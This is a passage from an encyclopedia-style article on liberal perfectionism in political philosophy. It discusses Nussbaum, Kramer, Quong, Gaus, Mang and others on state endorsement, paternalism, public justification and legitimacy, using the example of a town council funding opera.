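The public goods reply is a good defence of many policies that perfectionists favour, including parks, murals and grants to keep a town's only theatre open, but it is much less useful as a defence of perfectionism. If citizens already value something and merely fail to coordinate, the state can cite their wishes, and it adds little by saying that the thing is truly valuable. The state does need the perfectionist judgment when citizens do not value the thing enough, but if it then acts for their own good, it seems to be correcting their choices.

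Some policies are clearly perfectionist without being paternalistic, and *Perfectionism and Paternalism*, a reference entry, also holds that perfectionism in politics need not involve state paternalism. Support for opera on behalf of future generations is one example, at least if the council thinks opera worth passing on and is not just guessing what they will want. Wall points out that a state might also promote excellence in art and science for its own sake, whether or not this makes anyone's life better, and Quong concedes that such a policy is not paternalistic. A council that pays a great soprano because it thinks such singing ought to exist is not judging how well Ana or Cy spends an evening, though Cy can still ask why he should help to pay for it.

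## Official endorsement and the charge of insult, from 2011

Suppose the council drops the opera grant and instead passes a resolution declaring that people who know opera live richer lives than people who spend their evenings watching football. The resolution costs Cy nothing, so if the council wrongs him, it does so only by publicly stating its opinion of how he lives.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in "Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism" (2011) that a government can wrong its citizens in this way. Her argument concerned religions and philosophies, and her main target was Raz, who wanted a liberal state to rest on the value of autonomy. A Peruvian law journal later published the article in Spanish in two parts, *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte I)* (2016) and *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)* (2017).

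### Equal respect and official rankings

Nussbaum uses "respect" to mean a way of treating people, which need not involve admiring them. Respecting people equally means treating each as an end, with the same worth as anyone else. We owe this to people and not to their doctrines, so a Catholic can respect an atheist while thinking him entirely wrong about God. But she adds that people's deepest convictions are closely connected to who they are and to their search for meaning, so a government that publicly disparages those convictions also marks the people who hold them as worth less than other citizens. She calls this public ranking of some citizens below others "expressive subordination".

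Friends criticise each other's beliefs all the time, so Nussbaum has to explain why it is worse when a government does it. A friend can judge when and how to raise the subject, while a government sends the same message to everybody. More importantly, a government controls the laws and opportunities that shape people's lives. If it declares Christianity the best religion, a Hindu has reason to expect that courts and schools will act on that opinion, whereas a Christian who tells her the same thing over dinner has no such power. This is persuasive, but it suggests that part of the wrong is the prospect of worse treatment later, and a constitution that reliably protected her rights would largely remove that prospect. Nussbaum thinks the declaration would be wrong even then.

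Her main example is a state that endorses personal autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life. A Catholic nun who has vowed obedience, or an Old Order Amish farmer who follows his church's rules, could live as before. But Nussbaum argues that their government would be declaring every day that a view they cannot in conscience accept is correct and that their own is mistaken. She concludes that they would be second-class citizens. She compares such a state to one with an established church, and thinks it makes no difference that the official doctrine is secular.

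Nussbaum still wants the nun to be free to leave her convent. Following Rawls, she defends "political autonomy", under which the state protects people who want to change their way of life and makes sure that children learn about the alternatives, but does not declare that self-directed lives are better than obedient ones. Two governments could therefore pass the same law requiring Amish children to learn about life outside their community, but for different reasons. One might argue that every citizen must have a real opportunity to leave, and the other that chosen lives are better than inherited ones. Amish parents lose the same control over their children either way, and the first reason would not comfort some of them much. But only the second reason insults them, just as a landlord insults a tenant if she evicts him because she considers him riff-raff, but not if she needs the flat for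 her mother.

Nussbaum applies the same rule to public school teachers, who speak for the state. A teacher may tell pupils that rational argument is essential when citizens of different faiths debate a law or scientists test a hypothesis. But the teacher may not tell pupils to live by reason instead of faith, because some of them belong to religions that put faith first.

A government cannot avoid the problem by praising every religion. Raz thinks many incompatible ways of life are good, but Nussbaum points out that most religious believers reject this. If a state declares Islam, Hinduism and atheism equally sound, it contradicts everyone who believes only one of them is. She thinks the state should not grade doctrines at all, unless they deny that citizens are equal.

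Nussbaum judges whether a government endorsement is improper by a test that US Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed in a 1984 case about a Christmas nativity scene. A government action fails the test if an objective observer who knew its history and context would see it as a public statement of endorsement or disapproval that marks some citizens as outsiders. O'Connor voted to allow the nativity scene, so the test is less strict than it sounds. The council plainly endorses opera in its resolution, but a sensible observer would probably not conclude that Cy is an outsider in his own town. The observer might conclude this if the councillors had spent years sneering at the part of town where most football fans live.

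### Criticising a pursuit without demeaning its followers

Nussbaum counts as reasonable any citizen who respects others as equals, even one who believes in astrology without evidence. Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, replied that an adequate account of respect must also refer to how people form their beliefs. Tomaštík and Baroš side with Wall and object that Nussbaum's kind of respect protects a person's current beliefs but neglects her ability to revise them. They conclude that a government may call a belief unreasonable without disrespecting the person who holds it.

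This distinction works well for activities like playing slot machines. If a machine pays back 92 cents of every dollar, someone who makes 500 one-dollar bets loses $40 on average, and a neutral state could print that on a notice as consumer information. If a city adds that playing the machines is a poor way to spend an evening, even for people who can afford it, it is making a perfectionist judgment. A regular player may find this annoying, but he could quit tomorrow and remain the same person in every way that matters to him, and he may even agree with the notice while he plays. Tomaštík and Baroš, citing Wall, hold that the state can challenge such peripheral commitments without disrespect, even if Nussbaum is right about deeper ones. Football is also peripheral in this sense for most people, though a supporter whose family has followed one club for four generations might disagree.

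The distinction is harder to apply to a religion that forms someone's identity. Suppose the government declared the nun's life of obedience inferior. Tomaštík and Baroš argue that even this need not be disrespectful, because people can examine and abandon their religious commitments. They are right that a nun who leaves her order is still the same person, with the same rights, but her ability to leave doesn't make the criticism harmless. People can lose a rural accent with enough lessons, yet a government that called the accent stupid would still insult everyone who has it. The nun has organised her whole life around her vow, so she can hardly separate an official judgment on obedience from a judgment on herself.

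However, Nussbaum's own exceptions show that the depth of a conviction does not settle whether the state may criticise it. She allows the state to criticise doctrines that support slavery or the political subordination of women, and such a doctrine can be as central to a man's identity as a vow is to a nun's. His government publicly rejects what he cares about most, but he keeps his vote and his freedom to speak. Fox (2016) discusses a stronger view from the political theorist Corey Brettschneider, who thinks that a state should permit hateful opinions but also try to persuade the people who hold them to adopt its values. If a state can do this and still treat them as equal citizens, then public criticism of a person's deepest beliefs does not always make that person a second-class citizen. Nussbaum could answer that a state cannot stand for equality without contradicting people who deny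 it, but can govern well without an opinion on monastic vows. That is a good reason for tact, but it treats the insult as a harm that needs a justification, which a perfectionist could accept.

The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that most religions and traditional cultures were deeply sexist, and that the state should use public persuasion against them. Nussbaum considers this the best argument against her own position. She concedes that a state that insists only on women's equality as citizens will probably change attitudes more slowly, but she still thinks politics has no authority over who may become a priest.

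Perfectionists also have reasons to be quiet about religion. Tomaštík and Baroš point out that a perfectionist who believes in many valuable ways of life cannot let the state prefer one of them arbitrarily, and that an attack on a doctrine may harm its followers or destabilise society. A government that told elderly nuns they had wasted their lives would make them miserable and persuade very few. Perfectionists and Nussbaum will therefore often recommend the same restraint. They would disagree about a gentle campaign that worked, because most of the perfectionist's reasons for restraint would no longer apply, while Nussbaum's still would.

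### Kramer on busybodies and excellence

Matthew Kramer argues in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017) that official praise might be wrong even if nobody feels insulted by it. His argument concerns the character of the state rather than the effect on citizens. Tahzib explains that Kramer had earlier argued the same way about torture. In Kramer's view, torturing someone who cannot feel pain is still wrong, partly because it taints the torturers and the government they serve.

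Kramer objects to what he calls edificatory perfectionism, which tries to get citizens to lead more wholesome, cultivated or autonomous lives. He thinks a state with this aim has the mentality of a "quidnunc", an old word for a busybody. He imagines a woman who gives her fellow villagers boxes of homemade fudge to inspire them to live properly. She is self-aggrandising because she treats their private habits as her concern, and self-abasing because her own success comes to depend on whether they change. Kramer thinks a government that sets out to improve its citizens shares both faults, and that this is always wrong. He means that such an outlook best explains the government's policies, whatever its officials privately feel.

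Kramer does not conclude that the opera house should lose its grant. He defends aspirational perfectionism, under which the state may promote outstanding achievements because every citizen needs to live in an excellent society for a robust sense of self-respect to be warranted. Kramer (2017, The Journal of Ethics) connects this idea of warranted self-respect with Rawls. On this view, a council could defend cheap tickets by their effects on the performers, without aiming to change Ana's taste. The discount brings in Ana and others like her, the larger audience encourages composers and singers, and some of them produce great work. Their achievements help give everyone, including Cy, grounds for self-respect.

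The link between great art and Cy's self-respect is doubtful. A good nurse in a country without great composers seems to have good reason to respect herself. Kramer could say that other kinds of excellence would do, but then a country with brilliant scientists and footballers might not need the opera. Tahzib also thinks that aspirational perfectionism is a form of neutrality, since neutralists can support the arts to promote neutral values such as self-respect. That is a fair point about its aim, but officials would still have to judge which achievements are excellent, and a football fan might disagree with them.

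Tahzib mainly objects to the comparison with a busybody. A busybody meddles in what is none of her business, but Raz and Wall hold that helping people to live well is part of the state's business. Raz derives this duty from the value of autonomy, and Wall from welfare, fairness and the self-respect that citizens merit. If either is right, a government that promotes opera is more like a local magistrate doing her job. Unlike the self-appointed busybody, it also has a mandate from the voters. Kramer therefore has to show that these duties do not exist, and he cannot use the comparison to do so without begging the question. Tahzib notes that Paul Billingham and Anthony Taylor made the same point in their article for The American Journal of Jurisprudence's *Symposium on Matthew Kramer's Liberalism with Excellence* (2018). They also argued that Kramer's separate appeal to the value of freedom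 fails to show that edificatory policies are impermissible.

Even if the state has no such duty, the faults Kramer describes may not make its policies wrong. In one of Tahzib's examples, a woman gives money to famine relief in a self-congratulatory spirit. This is a flaw in her character, but she is still allowed to give. A smug arts council might likewise deserve dislike without having done anything impermissible. Doing more than duty requires is also not always meddling. A neighbour who brings soup to a sick man may have no duty to do so, and he will probably be grateful unless he has asked her to leave him alone.

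### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Kramer thinks the state may give citizens information and leave them to decide. Recommending Verdi to Ana also seems more respectful than offering her a discount, since the councillors would appeal only to her judgment.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker is motivated by distrust of her ability to decide, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to settle. Suppose Ana sang in an opera chorus for years and quit because she was tired of opera. A councillor writes to tell her how moving the music is. Everything in the letter is true, and she can throw it away. But he has presumed that she has not weighed the reasons for going to the opera, his letter makes this obvious, and how she spends her evenings is her own business. He has much the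 same attitude as the paternalist in Quong's moral status argument, although he has offered her no money.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the more favourable view that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. Galley is writing about moral questions, on which people have a better claim to one another's attention than on how to spend an evening. The two views are also partly compatible. The councillor treats Ana as able to weigh reasons when he gives her some, but he may suggest that she has failed to weigh them by writing to her uninvited.

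Critics of Tsai disagree with him about what makes such persuasion wrong. According to *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on his article, objectionable persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to a person's will, not because it makes her life less valuable. On this account, Ana's wishes matter most, so if she has asked the council to stop writing, the next letter wrongs her however tactful it is. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about inquiry, which roughly means that it interferes with how someone finds things out in order to improve what she knows or understands. Giving away the answer to a puzzle fits this description, but a poster about opera hardly does, since Ana can still go and judge for herself.

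Official advice can avoid these objections in several ways. The council can announce a new production or send out the season's programme, which only gives people information. It can also advise residents who ask, as a librarian does, since they have invited the advice. If it addresses everyone, it implies little about Ana in particular, like the stranger in Turner's example who delivers park tickets at random. It should also state its reasons openly and leave people room to reject them. Fox criticises Brettschneider for paying too little attention to the dangers of non-rational persuasion, and a council that relied on flattering images and constant repetition would not be appealing to anyone's judgment.

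A leaflet announcing that *Otello* opens on Friday, with a page on why critics admire it, easily meets these conditions. A billboard telling residents to stop wasting their evenings on football does not. It also addresses everyone, but the council gives no reasons and assumes that the fans have never thought about how they want to spend their time.

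## Public justification when no one is forced

A leaflet about *Otello* doesn't require anyone to do anything and need not insult anyone. Some liberals would still object if the council's reason for printing it were that opera makes people's lives better. They hold that citizens owe one another reasons that every reasonable citizen can accept, and Cy does not accept this one. Their objection depends on whether printing a leaflet needs public justification, not on whether the leaflet annoys Cy or what the councillors think of his judgment. Liberals disagree about which acts need such justification.

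### Coercion and taxes

On one view, only coercion needs public justification. Gerald Gaus starts from the idea that it is wrong to coerce people without justifying it to them. As Mang presents Gaus's argument, nobody is naturally under anyone else's moral authority, so a government that coerces people must give each of them a justification that holds from their own point of view. Gaus concludes that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it.

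Gaus's example of smoking shows that public justification is very demanding. People may all agree that health and pleasure are good and still disagree about how much pleasure is worth a given risk to health. Some smokers will therefore have no conclusive reason to accept a measure that puts health first. On Gaus's view, a shared value is not enough to justify a policy if people reasonably rank it differently against other values.

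In *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, Boettcher (2017) discusses a related view, on which a coercive law is justified if each qualified citizen has sufficient reason to endorse it. The citizens need not share a reason. Ben might endorse an opera grant because he loves Verdi, a hotelier because she wants guests, and a music teacher because she needs pupils. But if Cy has sufficient reason to reject the grant, it is not justified, however much the others would gain.

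Boettcher objects that doing nothing can also leave people open to coercion. If a state has no employment law, for example, workers may have little choice but to accept whatever terms an employer dictates. Some citizens will demand laws to prevent this, and others will reject those laws as coercive. For every possible set of property rules, some citizen might then have sufficient reason to reject it, so none would be justified. This is a serious problem for a theory of property, but less so for a theory of arts funding, because a town can do without an arts budget and leave no one open to coercion.

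An opera grant does not force anyone to attend, but Mang reports that Gaus and another neutralist, Thaddeus Metz, find coercion in the taxes that pay for such measures. Cy has to pay a tax bill for 40 even if he never goes to the opera.

Mang answers with two cases. In the first, a state promotes art by requiring citizens to attend art classes five times a week for three years and imprisoning anyone who refuses. In the second, the state spends a small part of its tax revenue on art museums and voluntary classes, and imprisons anyone who refuses to pay tax. John, a mature adult, rightly believes that art has no value for him, although it has value for most people. Both states threaten him with prison, but Mang thinks it would be a mistake to treat them as equivalent. The first state requires John to attend up to 780 classes. The second takes some of his money but leaves him free to live as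 he likes, so Mang calls its coercion indirect.

Mang adds that the state already taxes John for many other purposes, such as protecting basic rights, and that the museums only add one more. This is less convincing, because if the state raises John's taxes by 40 to build a museum, it threatens him with prison over that 40 for the sake of art. If it would have collected the money anyway, his complaint is only that it should have spent it on something else. The better argument is that handing over 40 interferes with John's life much less than attending three years of compulsory classes, even if the penalty for refusing is the same.

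Mang still thinks that indirect coercion needs justifying, and he sets two conditions. The state must use tax money to promote every citizen's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and each type of policy must be considerably and undeniably important to public welfare. He compares taxpayers to students who pay a college fee. A student who plans to do a doctorate has no use for a workshop on job interviews, but she may benefit from the college's scholarships, so she should judge the whole package instead of each service separately. Likewise, a hermit who gains nothing when the state promotes human relationships may gain a lot from its support for literature.

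The comparison is limited because students choose their college, while most people do not choose their country. It also addresses only the complaint that John gets nothing for his money. Mang also argues that John should care about other people's welfare. If art matters greatly to most people, John has good reason to accept a small tax for it, even if he never visits a museum. Most childless taxpayers accept a similar argument about schools. But John could agree that museums are good for other people and still think that those people should pay for them. Mang shows that a museum tax is far easier to justify than a compulsory art course, but he probably doesn't show that everyone has the conclusive reason that Gaus demands. Metz concedes that moderate perfectionism is substantially less coercive than the extreme kind.

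### An endorsement that costs nothing

If only coercion needs public justification, the council's resolution that opera lovers live richer lives needs none, because it orders nobody to do anything and spends no money. Under Gaus's argument, Cy has a complaint about the opera grant but not about the resolution.

That may seem the right result for opera. But suppose the council resolved, also at no cost, that Christianity is the true religion. Most liberals would think this improper, and a principle that applies only to coercion cannot explain why. Its defenders could borrow Nussbaum's argument that such a declaration demeans people of other faiths, but that argument does not depend on coercion.

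The political theorist Colin Bird offered a similar case in 2014, which Boettcher recounts. Without using taxes, a state promotes one view of the good life through voluntary courses, research grants and public memorials, all funded by a lottery that nobody has to enter. Bird thinks the policy still needs public justification because a democracy acts in the name of all its citizens, who are equal co-authors of what it does. Some of them could not condone this policy, that is, be willing to associate themselves with it.

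Bird distinguishes two complaints a citizen can make. One is that a policy is mistaken, for example because the courses teach nothing. The other is that she cannot reconcile her convictions with the standpoint from which the state justifies the policy. According to Bird, a state that coerces people has to answer the first complaint, whereas public justification is meant to answer the second. He concludes that public justification isn't about coercion at all.

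Boettcher replies with the example of a neighbourhood association. Its members hold a weekly game night and spend the profits on voluntary youth programmes that oppose rigid gender roles. They act on a progressive religious creed that most residents share. Some traditionalists dislike the programmes and resent living in a neighbourhood famous for them. They cannot reconcile their convictions with what is done in the neighbourhood's name, but no liberal who values freedom of association would say that the association owes them a public justification.

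Boettcher thinks the state differs from the association in three ways. People normally cannot avoid belonging to a political society, the state governs by laws it backs with force, and its institutions have the final say in disputes, including disputes about coercion. He thinks these features explain why citizens owe one another public justification even for a decision that coerces nobody, such as how to spend the lottery money.

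This explains why we expect more of a state than of a neighbourhood association, but it may not cover the resolution about opera. Boettcher's principle applies to decisions about society's basic institutions, including decisions made within them about how to use public money. The resolution uses no money and changes no institution. The force behind the law also probably does not affect everything an official does. A police officer who recommends a steakhouse to a tourist works for an organisation that uses force, but she need not justify her recommendation to vegetarians. If the resolution is different, it is probably because the council speaks officially for the whole town, which was Bird's point.

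### A test for reasons

The other main view is that citizens should exclude certain reasons from political decisions, whether or not the decisions involve force. The political theorist Andrew Lister distinguishes the two views by what happens when a proposal fails the test of public justification. The state must not act if the test applies to coercion, but if it applies to reasons, citizens must set aside the reason that failed and decide using the rest. In *Public reason and perfectionism*, Lister attributes the second view to Quong. Quong applies it to every exercise of political power, so he can object to a subsidy without tracing it back to a tax.

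The difference matters even for the ordinary opera grant. Suppose most residents support it because it will create jobs. Cy accepts that jobs are a good reason but thinks the town could create more of them by repairing the harbour. On Quong's view, the majority may outvote him, because both sides are weighing reasons they share. On the view Boettcher criticises, Cy defeats the grant if his own convictions give him sufficient reason to reject it. Quong also restricts citizens' use of their own reasons more than the other view does. He would not allow Ben to support the grant on the ground that Verdi enriches people's lives, even if every other resident supports it for some other reason.

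Quong insists on shared reasons partly because he values sincerity. Ivan Cerovac, introducing Quong's book in *Filozofija i društvo*, explains the worry that citizens would otherwise offer one another arguments they do not believe. Ben might care only about Verdi, for example, but tell a neighbour who cares about hotels that the grant helps them. The worry is reasonable, but Ben could avoid deceiving his neighbour by saying openly that he supports the grant for the music and that the neighbour has a different reason to support it.

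On Quong's view, endorsements that involve no spending are the hardest measures to justify, although on the coercion-based view they need no justification. A council can often defend a grant to an opera company on neutral grounds, such as tourism, and drop the claim that opera is good for people. It can't drop that claim from a resolution declaring that opera lovers live richer lives, because the claim is the resolution's whole content.

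Quong still needs to explain why the resolution counts as an exercise of political power. On Cerovac's account, Quong means cases where citizens exercise power over one another, and it is hard to see what power the resolution gives anyone over Cy. Quong's 2014 reply to Kulenović suggests an answer. He wrote that citizens should decide for themselves which pursuits have intrinsic value, and that the state should not use its authority to promote such views "in the name of the entire political community". On this reading, the council wrongs Cy by committing him, as a member of the town, to an opinion that he rejects. That complaint is real, but it seems small, because anyone who knows how councils work will understand that the resolution records the majority's opinion, and Cy can publicly disagree.

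### From good policies to duties

Another of Quong's arguments concerns the state's right to rule. It begins with A. John Simmons's distinction between justifying a state and showing that it is legitimate. We justify a state by pointing to its merits, such as safe streets and good hospitals. To show that it is legitimate, we must explain why its citizens have a duty to obey it and why it may force them to. The state's merits do not establish its legitimacy. Quong compares a perfectionist state to a tour company that makes you pay for a tour because you will benefit from it. The company has no right to your money, even if you would love the tour.

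Quong thinks perfectionists cannot explain where the state's right comes from. Raz made the most influential attempt, which Quong outlined to Marshall. Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that apply to him by following the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgment. Suppose several people witness a bad accident, and one of them is a doctor. The others will help the victims more effectively by following her orders than by improvising. Quong agrees that they have a duty to obey her, within limits.

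Quong then imagines that you spend your evenings watching repeats of a favourite sitcom, though you have more reason to learn chess. Your aunt sees this more clearly than you do, and you would choose better if you treated her instructions as binding. By Raz's test she would seem to have authority over your evenings, but clearly she does not. Ignoring her advice might be foolish, but it would not violate a duty to obey her. Quong borrows the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that someone who knows best therefore has the right to command.

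Raz anticipated this worry and replied that people often have reason to make personal decisions for themselves, so they would not do better by obeying someone else. Quong answers that some personal decisions matter so much that getting them right is more important than making them independently. Someone choosing between two treatments for a serious illness might do much better to follow her aunt, a surgeon, but the aunt still has no right to choose for her. Quong seems correct. Raz can explain why an aunt usually lacks authority, but not why she lacks it even when she is right about something important.

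Quong keeps the part of Raz's account that fits the doctor. He thinks one way to gain authority over people is to help them fulfil their duties of justice better than they could by themselves. The doctor has authority over the bystanders because they have a duty of justice to help the victims, and she helps them fulfil it. You have no duty of justice to learn chess, so no one can gain authority over you this way by helping you learn it. On his view, a state can demand taxes for courts and fair incomes, but not merely because the money will make the taxpayers' lives better.

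### Whose good the tax serves

In his 2015 thesis, Mang argues that Quong misreads Raz. On Raz's view, the reasons that apply to each person include moral reasons to help others. A tax for opera could therefore rest on Cy's reasons to support his neighbours' well-being, without assuming anything about how he should spend his own evenings. That makes the council less like the aunt and more like the doctor. This is a good point, but it only partly defends Raz, because his account also covers reasons about one's own good. He still has to explain why the aunt has no authority.

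Mang prefers a defence that does not rely on Raz. He says the question is whether citizens must pay for perfectionist policies, since a state might be free to adopt a policy without having the right to make people fund it. His first answer is that other people's well-being gives each citizen a strong moral reason to pay. But the gap Simmons identified applies here too. Cy may have a strong moral reason to give money to a children's charity, but that does not give the charity the right to take it from him.

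Mang's other answer starts from the duty to support just institutions, which Quong accepts. Mang argues that citizens should therefore support fair procedures for making collective decisions, and that such procedures can produce perfectionist policies. If the town votes fairly for an opera grant, Cy should pay for the same reason he pays for any other decision he voted against. This explains why a losing voter might owe the money, but it doesn't settle what people may vote on. A fair vote to establish a church would not oblige an atheist to pay for it, and Quong would say that the opera grant has the same defect on a smaller scale.

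Perfectionists can also accept Quong's account of authority and argue that citizens have more duties of justice than he admits. Billingham points to Raz's duty to secure an adequate range of options for others. If citizens have this duty, a state that taxes them to keep the only theatre open is helping them do what they already owe. Quong replies that people with fair shares would not need such policies, but Billingham objects that this merely repeats the charge of paternalism. Quong introduced the legitimacy argument to show that perfectionist policies would be wrong even if they weren't paternalistic, so he can't rely on that charge here. A subsidy for a theatre that would otherwise close, although everyone wants it to stay open, is a clear example of a policy that could meet both objections.

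Quong also considers a perfectionist theory of fair shares, on which each person should receive whatever she needs to flourish as much as everyone else. He objects that such a theory either requires compensating people for their irresponsible choices or recommends much the same distribution as a neutral theory. If Ana gambles away her share and Ben saves his, equal flourishing might require Ben to give Ana some of what he saved. Lister answers that perfectionists can aim at equal opportunities to flourish and still hold Ana responsible for gambling, but would differ from neutralists about what counts as an opportunity. Suppose the residents of two towns have equal incomes, but only one town has a library. A neutralist who measures shares by market prices might think the towns equally well off, while a perfectionist would count the library as an additional opportunity to flourish.

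### The exchange of 2012 and policies that command nothing

Chan replied to Quong in "Political Authority and Perfectionism" (*Philosophy and Public Issues*, 2012). According to Billingham, Chan defended a different view of state legitimacy, and Quong answered him in the same issue. The dispute matters most for policies that require something of citizens. Moderate perfectionism requires little of them, so its defenders can also ask how much legitimacy, in Quong's sense, it needs.

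An opera grant involves at least two acts by the council, collecting 40 from Cy and paying the opera house. Collecting the money requires authority, because the council claims that Cy has a duty to pay and will penalise him if he refuses. Paying the opera house imposes no duty on him. If a rich resident left the town the same sum in her will, to spend as it chose, the council could pay the opera house without demanding anything from Cy. It would need no authority over him to do this, just as a friend needs no authority over you to give you a concert ticket.

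The council would still have to spend the bequest for the residents' benefit, and not on the mayor's garden, because it holds the money for the town. But this is a trustee's duty, and it concerns whether the council uses the money properly. Quong could say that a proper use must rest on reasons that all the beneficiaries can accept. That would repeat his test for reasons, which the aunt example doesn't support. The example shows only that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command.

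The resolution is a simpler case because it demands nothing. The council needs no authority to recommend opera, just as your aunt needs none to tell you that chess would be better for you than the sitcom. So the argument about legitimacy is a serious objection to taxing people for their own good, but it does not apply to endorsements or to spending that needs no tax. Kulenović thought that the charge of illegitimacy rests mostly on the charges about autonomy and paternalism. This claim goes a little too far, because Simmons's question about the tax remains even if the council respects everyone's judgment.

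### Opposing paternalism without public justification

Quong presents his objections to perfectionism as parts of one position, but a person can accept some of them and reject others. Lister shows this with two characters from Quong's book, Mike and Sara, who disagree about whether to ban recreational drugs. Mike supports a ban because he thinks seeking pleasure through intoxication perverts human nature. Quong argues that if Sara opposes the ban by appealing to the value of autonomy, she is relying on a controversial view of the good life, just as Mike is.

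Lister replies that Sara need not want the state to promote autonomy. She can hold that once adults have a minimum of rationality, others must respect their choices about their own lives, even when those choices make their lives worse. She would then oppose all paternalism, including paternalistic subsidies. But she might admit that some reasonable people reject her view, and think the state should act on it anyway because it is true, in which case she doesn't accept the demand for public justification.

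In his 2014 reply, Quong says Sara's position is still perfectionist. Suppose some Puritans try to stop people from taking drugs by stealing the drugs. Sara wants the police to intervene, ultimately because of the value of autonomy, which the Puritans reject. The state would therefore be imposing a controversial view of the good on them. Sara might reply that the state is only stopping the Puritans from imposing their view on others. Quong answers that this reply works only if "imposing" means interfering wrongly, and Mike could use the word in the same way to defend his ban.

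Quong is right that Sara can't criticise Mike for relying on a controversial view. But the police are protecting the people whose drugs the Puritans want to steal, not trying to improve the Puritans' lives or correct their judgment. Sara's policy may lack public justification, but it is not paternalistic, so the two charges are different.

Lister also gives the example of second-hand smoke. A city deciding whether to ban smoking in restaurants has to weigh smokers' pleasure against other people's health. A ban meant to protect other diners isn't paternalistic towards smokers, so no one can object that the city doubts smokers' ability to run their own lives. But the ban still relies on a judgment about how much their pleasure matters. Lister thinks a strict requirement of public justification would exclude that judgment if it is controversial. Quong might be able to allow it, since he lets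 citizens rank shared reasons differently.

A policy may also be paternalistic even when it rests on a value that all citizens share. Suppose everyone accepts that health is good, and a state discourages smoking because it thinks smokers give health too little weight. A football fan who dislikes official condescension can therefore complain about a council that wants to improve his taste without relying on Quong's theory of public justification. He would need something like that theory to complain about a medal that the council awards to a soprano purely because great singing ought to exist. The medal implies nothing about his judgment, so he would have to object that the council is acting on a reason he cannot reasonably be expected to accept.

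## Whether judgments about the good can be justified to every reasonable citizen

Whether the football fan can fairly refuse the council's reason for the medal depends on how much agreement public justification requires. Mang reconstructs Gaus's argument as having two requirements. One is that an official who justifies coercion may not favour some reasonable citizens' standards of value over others', which rules out reasons taken from a religion or a complete philosophy of life.

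The second demand is that every citizen have a conclusive reason to accept the policy. A smoker who ranks his pleasure above his health may lack such a reason. Gaus concluded that almost all perfectionist policies fail this demand, because people almost always disagree about how to rank the values they share.

### Judgments that hold for most people

In his 2013 answer, Mang first weakens the claims that perfectionists make. Chan had relied on judgments like "human relationships contribute to a good life". A hermit who flourishes alone is a counterexample, and Mang allows that a few novelists and rock musicians may need hard drugs to do their best work. He therefore proposes "qualified judgments" that something is good or bad for "most, if not all, people". The hermit can agree that friendship is good for most people and still deny that it is good for him.

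A qualified judgment is a claim about value, not a report of opinion, so a poll could not prove it. Mang defends the judgment about friendship by pointing out that company relieves loneliness and stress, that people enjoy good news more when they can share it, and that friends help us do what we care about. He thinks such judgments are beyond reasonable doubt and do not depend on a complete doctrine of life. If he is right, every rational citizen should accept them, and the state can meet Gaus's first demand.

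This works better for friendship than for opera. Most people never go to the opera, and a council would struggle to show that opera is good for most of them. The council could instead say that art is good for most people, which Mang also believes. But Cy could agree and still ask why the money should go to opera.

Mang suggests that when people agree that Chinese and Western painting are both valuable but disagree about which is better, the state can support both. The case is harder when some people think a whole kind of art, such as postmodern art, has no value. Mang thinks this is less common, since few people would say confidently that jazz or table tennis is worthless for everyone. When it happens, the two sides can ask whether the disputed works do what they agree good art does, such as giving insight into the human condition. Mang would let independent bodies or non-governmental organisations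 make the decisions, and he advises them not to rely too much on their own view of which works are intrinsically better.

That is good advice for an arts council, but no council can afford to support everything. If its members distrust their own judgments about which activities are worth more, they will probably ask how many people each grant would benefit, and may well fund the football club over the opera house.

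To meet Gaus's second demand, Mang must also show that the state can support a good without ranking it above others. A programme that brings lonely residents together does not imply that friendship matters more than art, but it does seem to favour company over solitude. Mang replies that many goods have no serious rival, since hardly anyone pursues cowardice or ignorance instead of courage or knowledge. Where there is a rival, he considers how much each good matters to citizens as a whole. Friendship is very valuable to most citizens, while solitude is that valuable to only a few. A state that has to choose should therefore support friendship, though it can still admit that solitude is better for the hermit.

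The smoker can object that the disagreement remains, because he may also doubt the state's narrower claim that health outweighs pleasure for most people rather than for everyone. Mang has strong evidence about addiction to hard drugs, which can cause psychosis, organ damage and death, and often cuts addicts off from other people. The evidence is much weaker for someone who enjoys two cigars a week. Mang's answer to Gaus therefore works where a harm is severe and nearly universal, but it doesn't settle the closer cases that people argue about.

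### Fairness to the hermit

A hermit who accepts that friendship is good for most people may still think it unfair that he has to pay to promote it. Waldron made this complaint about subsidies in general, arguing that if officials subsidise option A, people who chose option B "have no reason to favor A". Metz made a similar objection. Both denied that the state could solve the problem by promoting different options in turn, since it would be absurd for a government to promote Christianity one year and Islam the next.

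Mang agrees about conflicting religions, but argues that a town can support both a choir and an observatory without contradicting itself. He therefore recommends "pluralistic promotion", in which the state supports enough different goods that every valuable way of life benefits from some of them. The hermit may get nothing from the town's community suppers but a great deal from its library, perhaps more than his sociable neighbours do.

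Suppose the town supports the suppers, a library, a gallery and a nature reserve, and taxes each resident 10 for each of them. The hermit gets nothing from the suppers. If each of the other three is worth 15 to him, he pays 40 for benefits worth 45. If each is worth only 13, he pays 40 for benefits worth 39, so he loses overall even though he benefits from most of the programme. Even in the first case he has a reason to want the suppers dropped, since he would then pay 30 for the same benefits.

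Mang would answer, as he did in the case of John and the art museums, that the hermit should also care about what the suppers do for other people. This gives the hermit a moral reason to pay, but the reason comes from his neighbours' welfare and would be just as good if he got nothing from the library. The variety of the programme, by contrast, makes it unlikely that the same person will always pay for other people's pleasures.

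Mang claims only that moderate perfectionism is not *necessarily* unfair to any group. If a government cannot avoid treating an ethnic minority seriously unfairly, he would give its members a tax cut or some other benefit. That is a reasonable remedy for people who lose badly and repeatedly, but it can't be a general one, because if a town refunded every resident for whatever he did not use, in effect only users would pay.

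### The asymmetry objection

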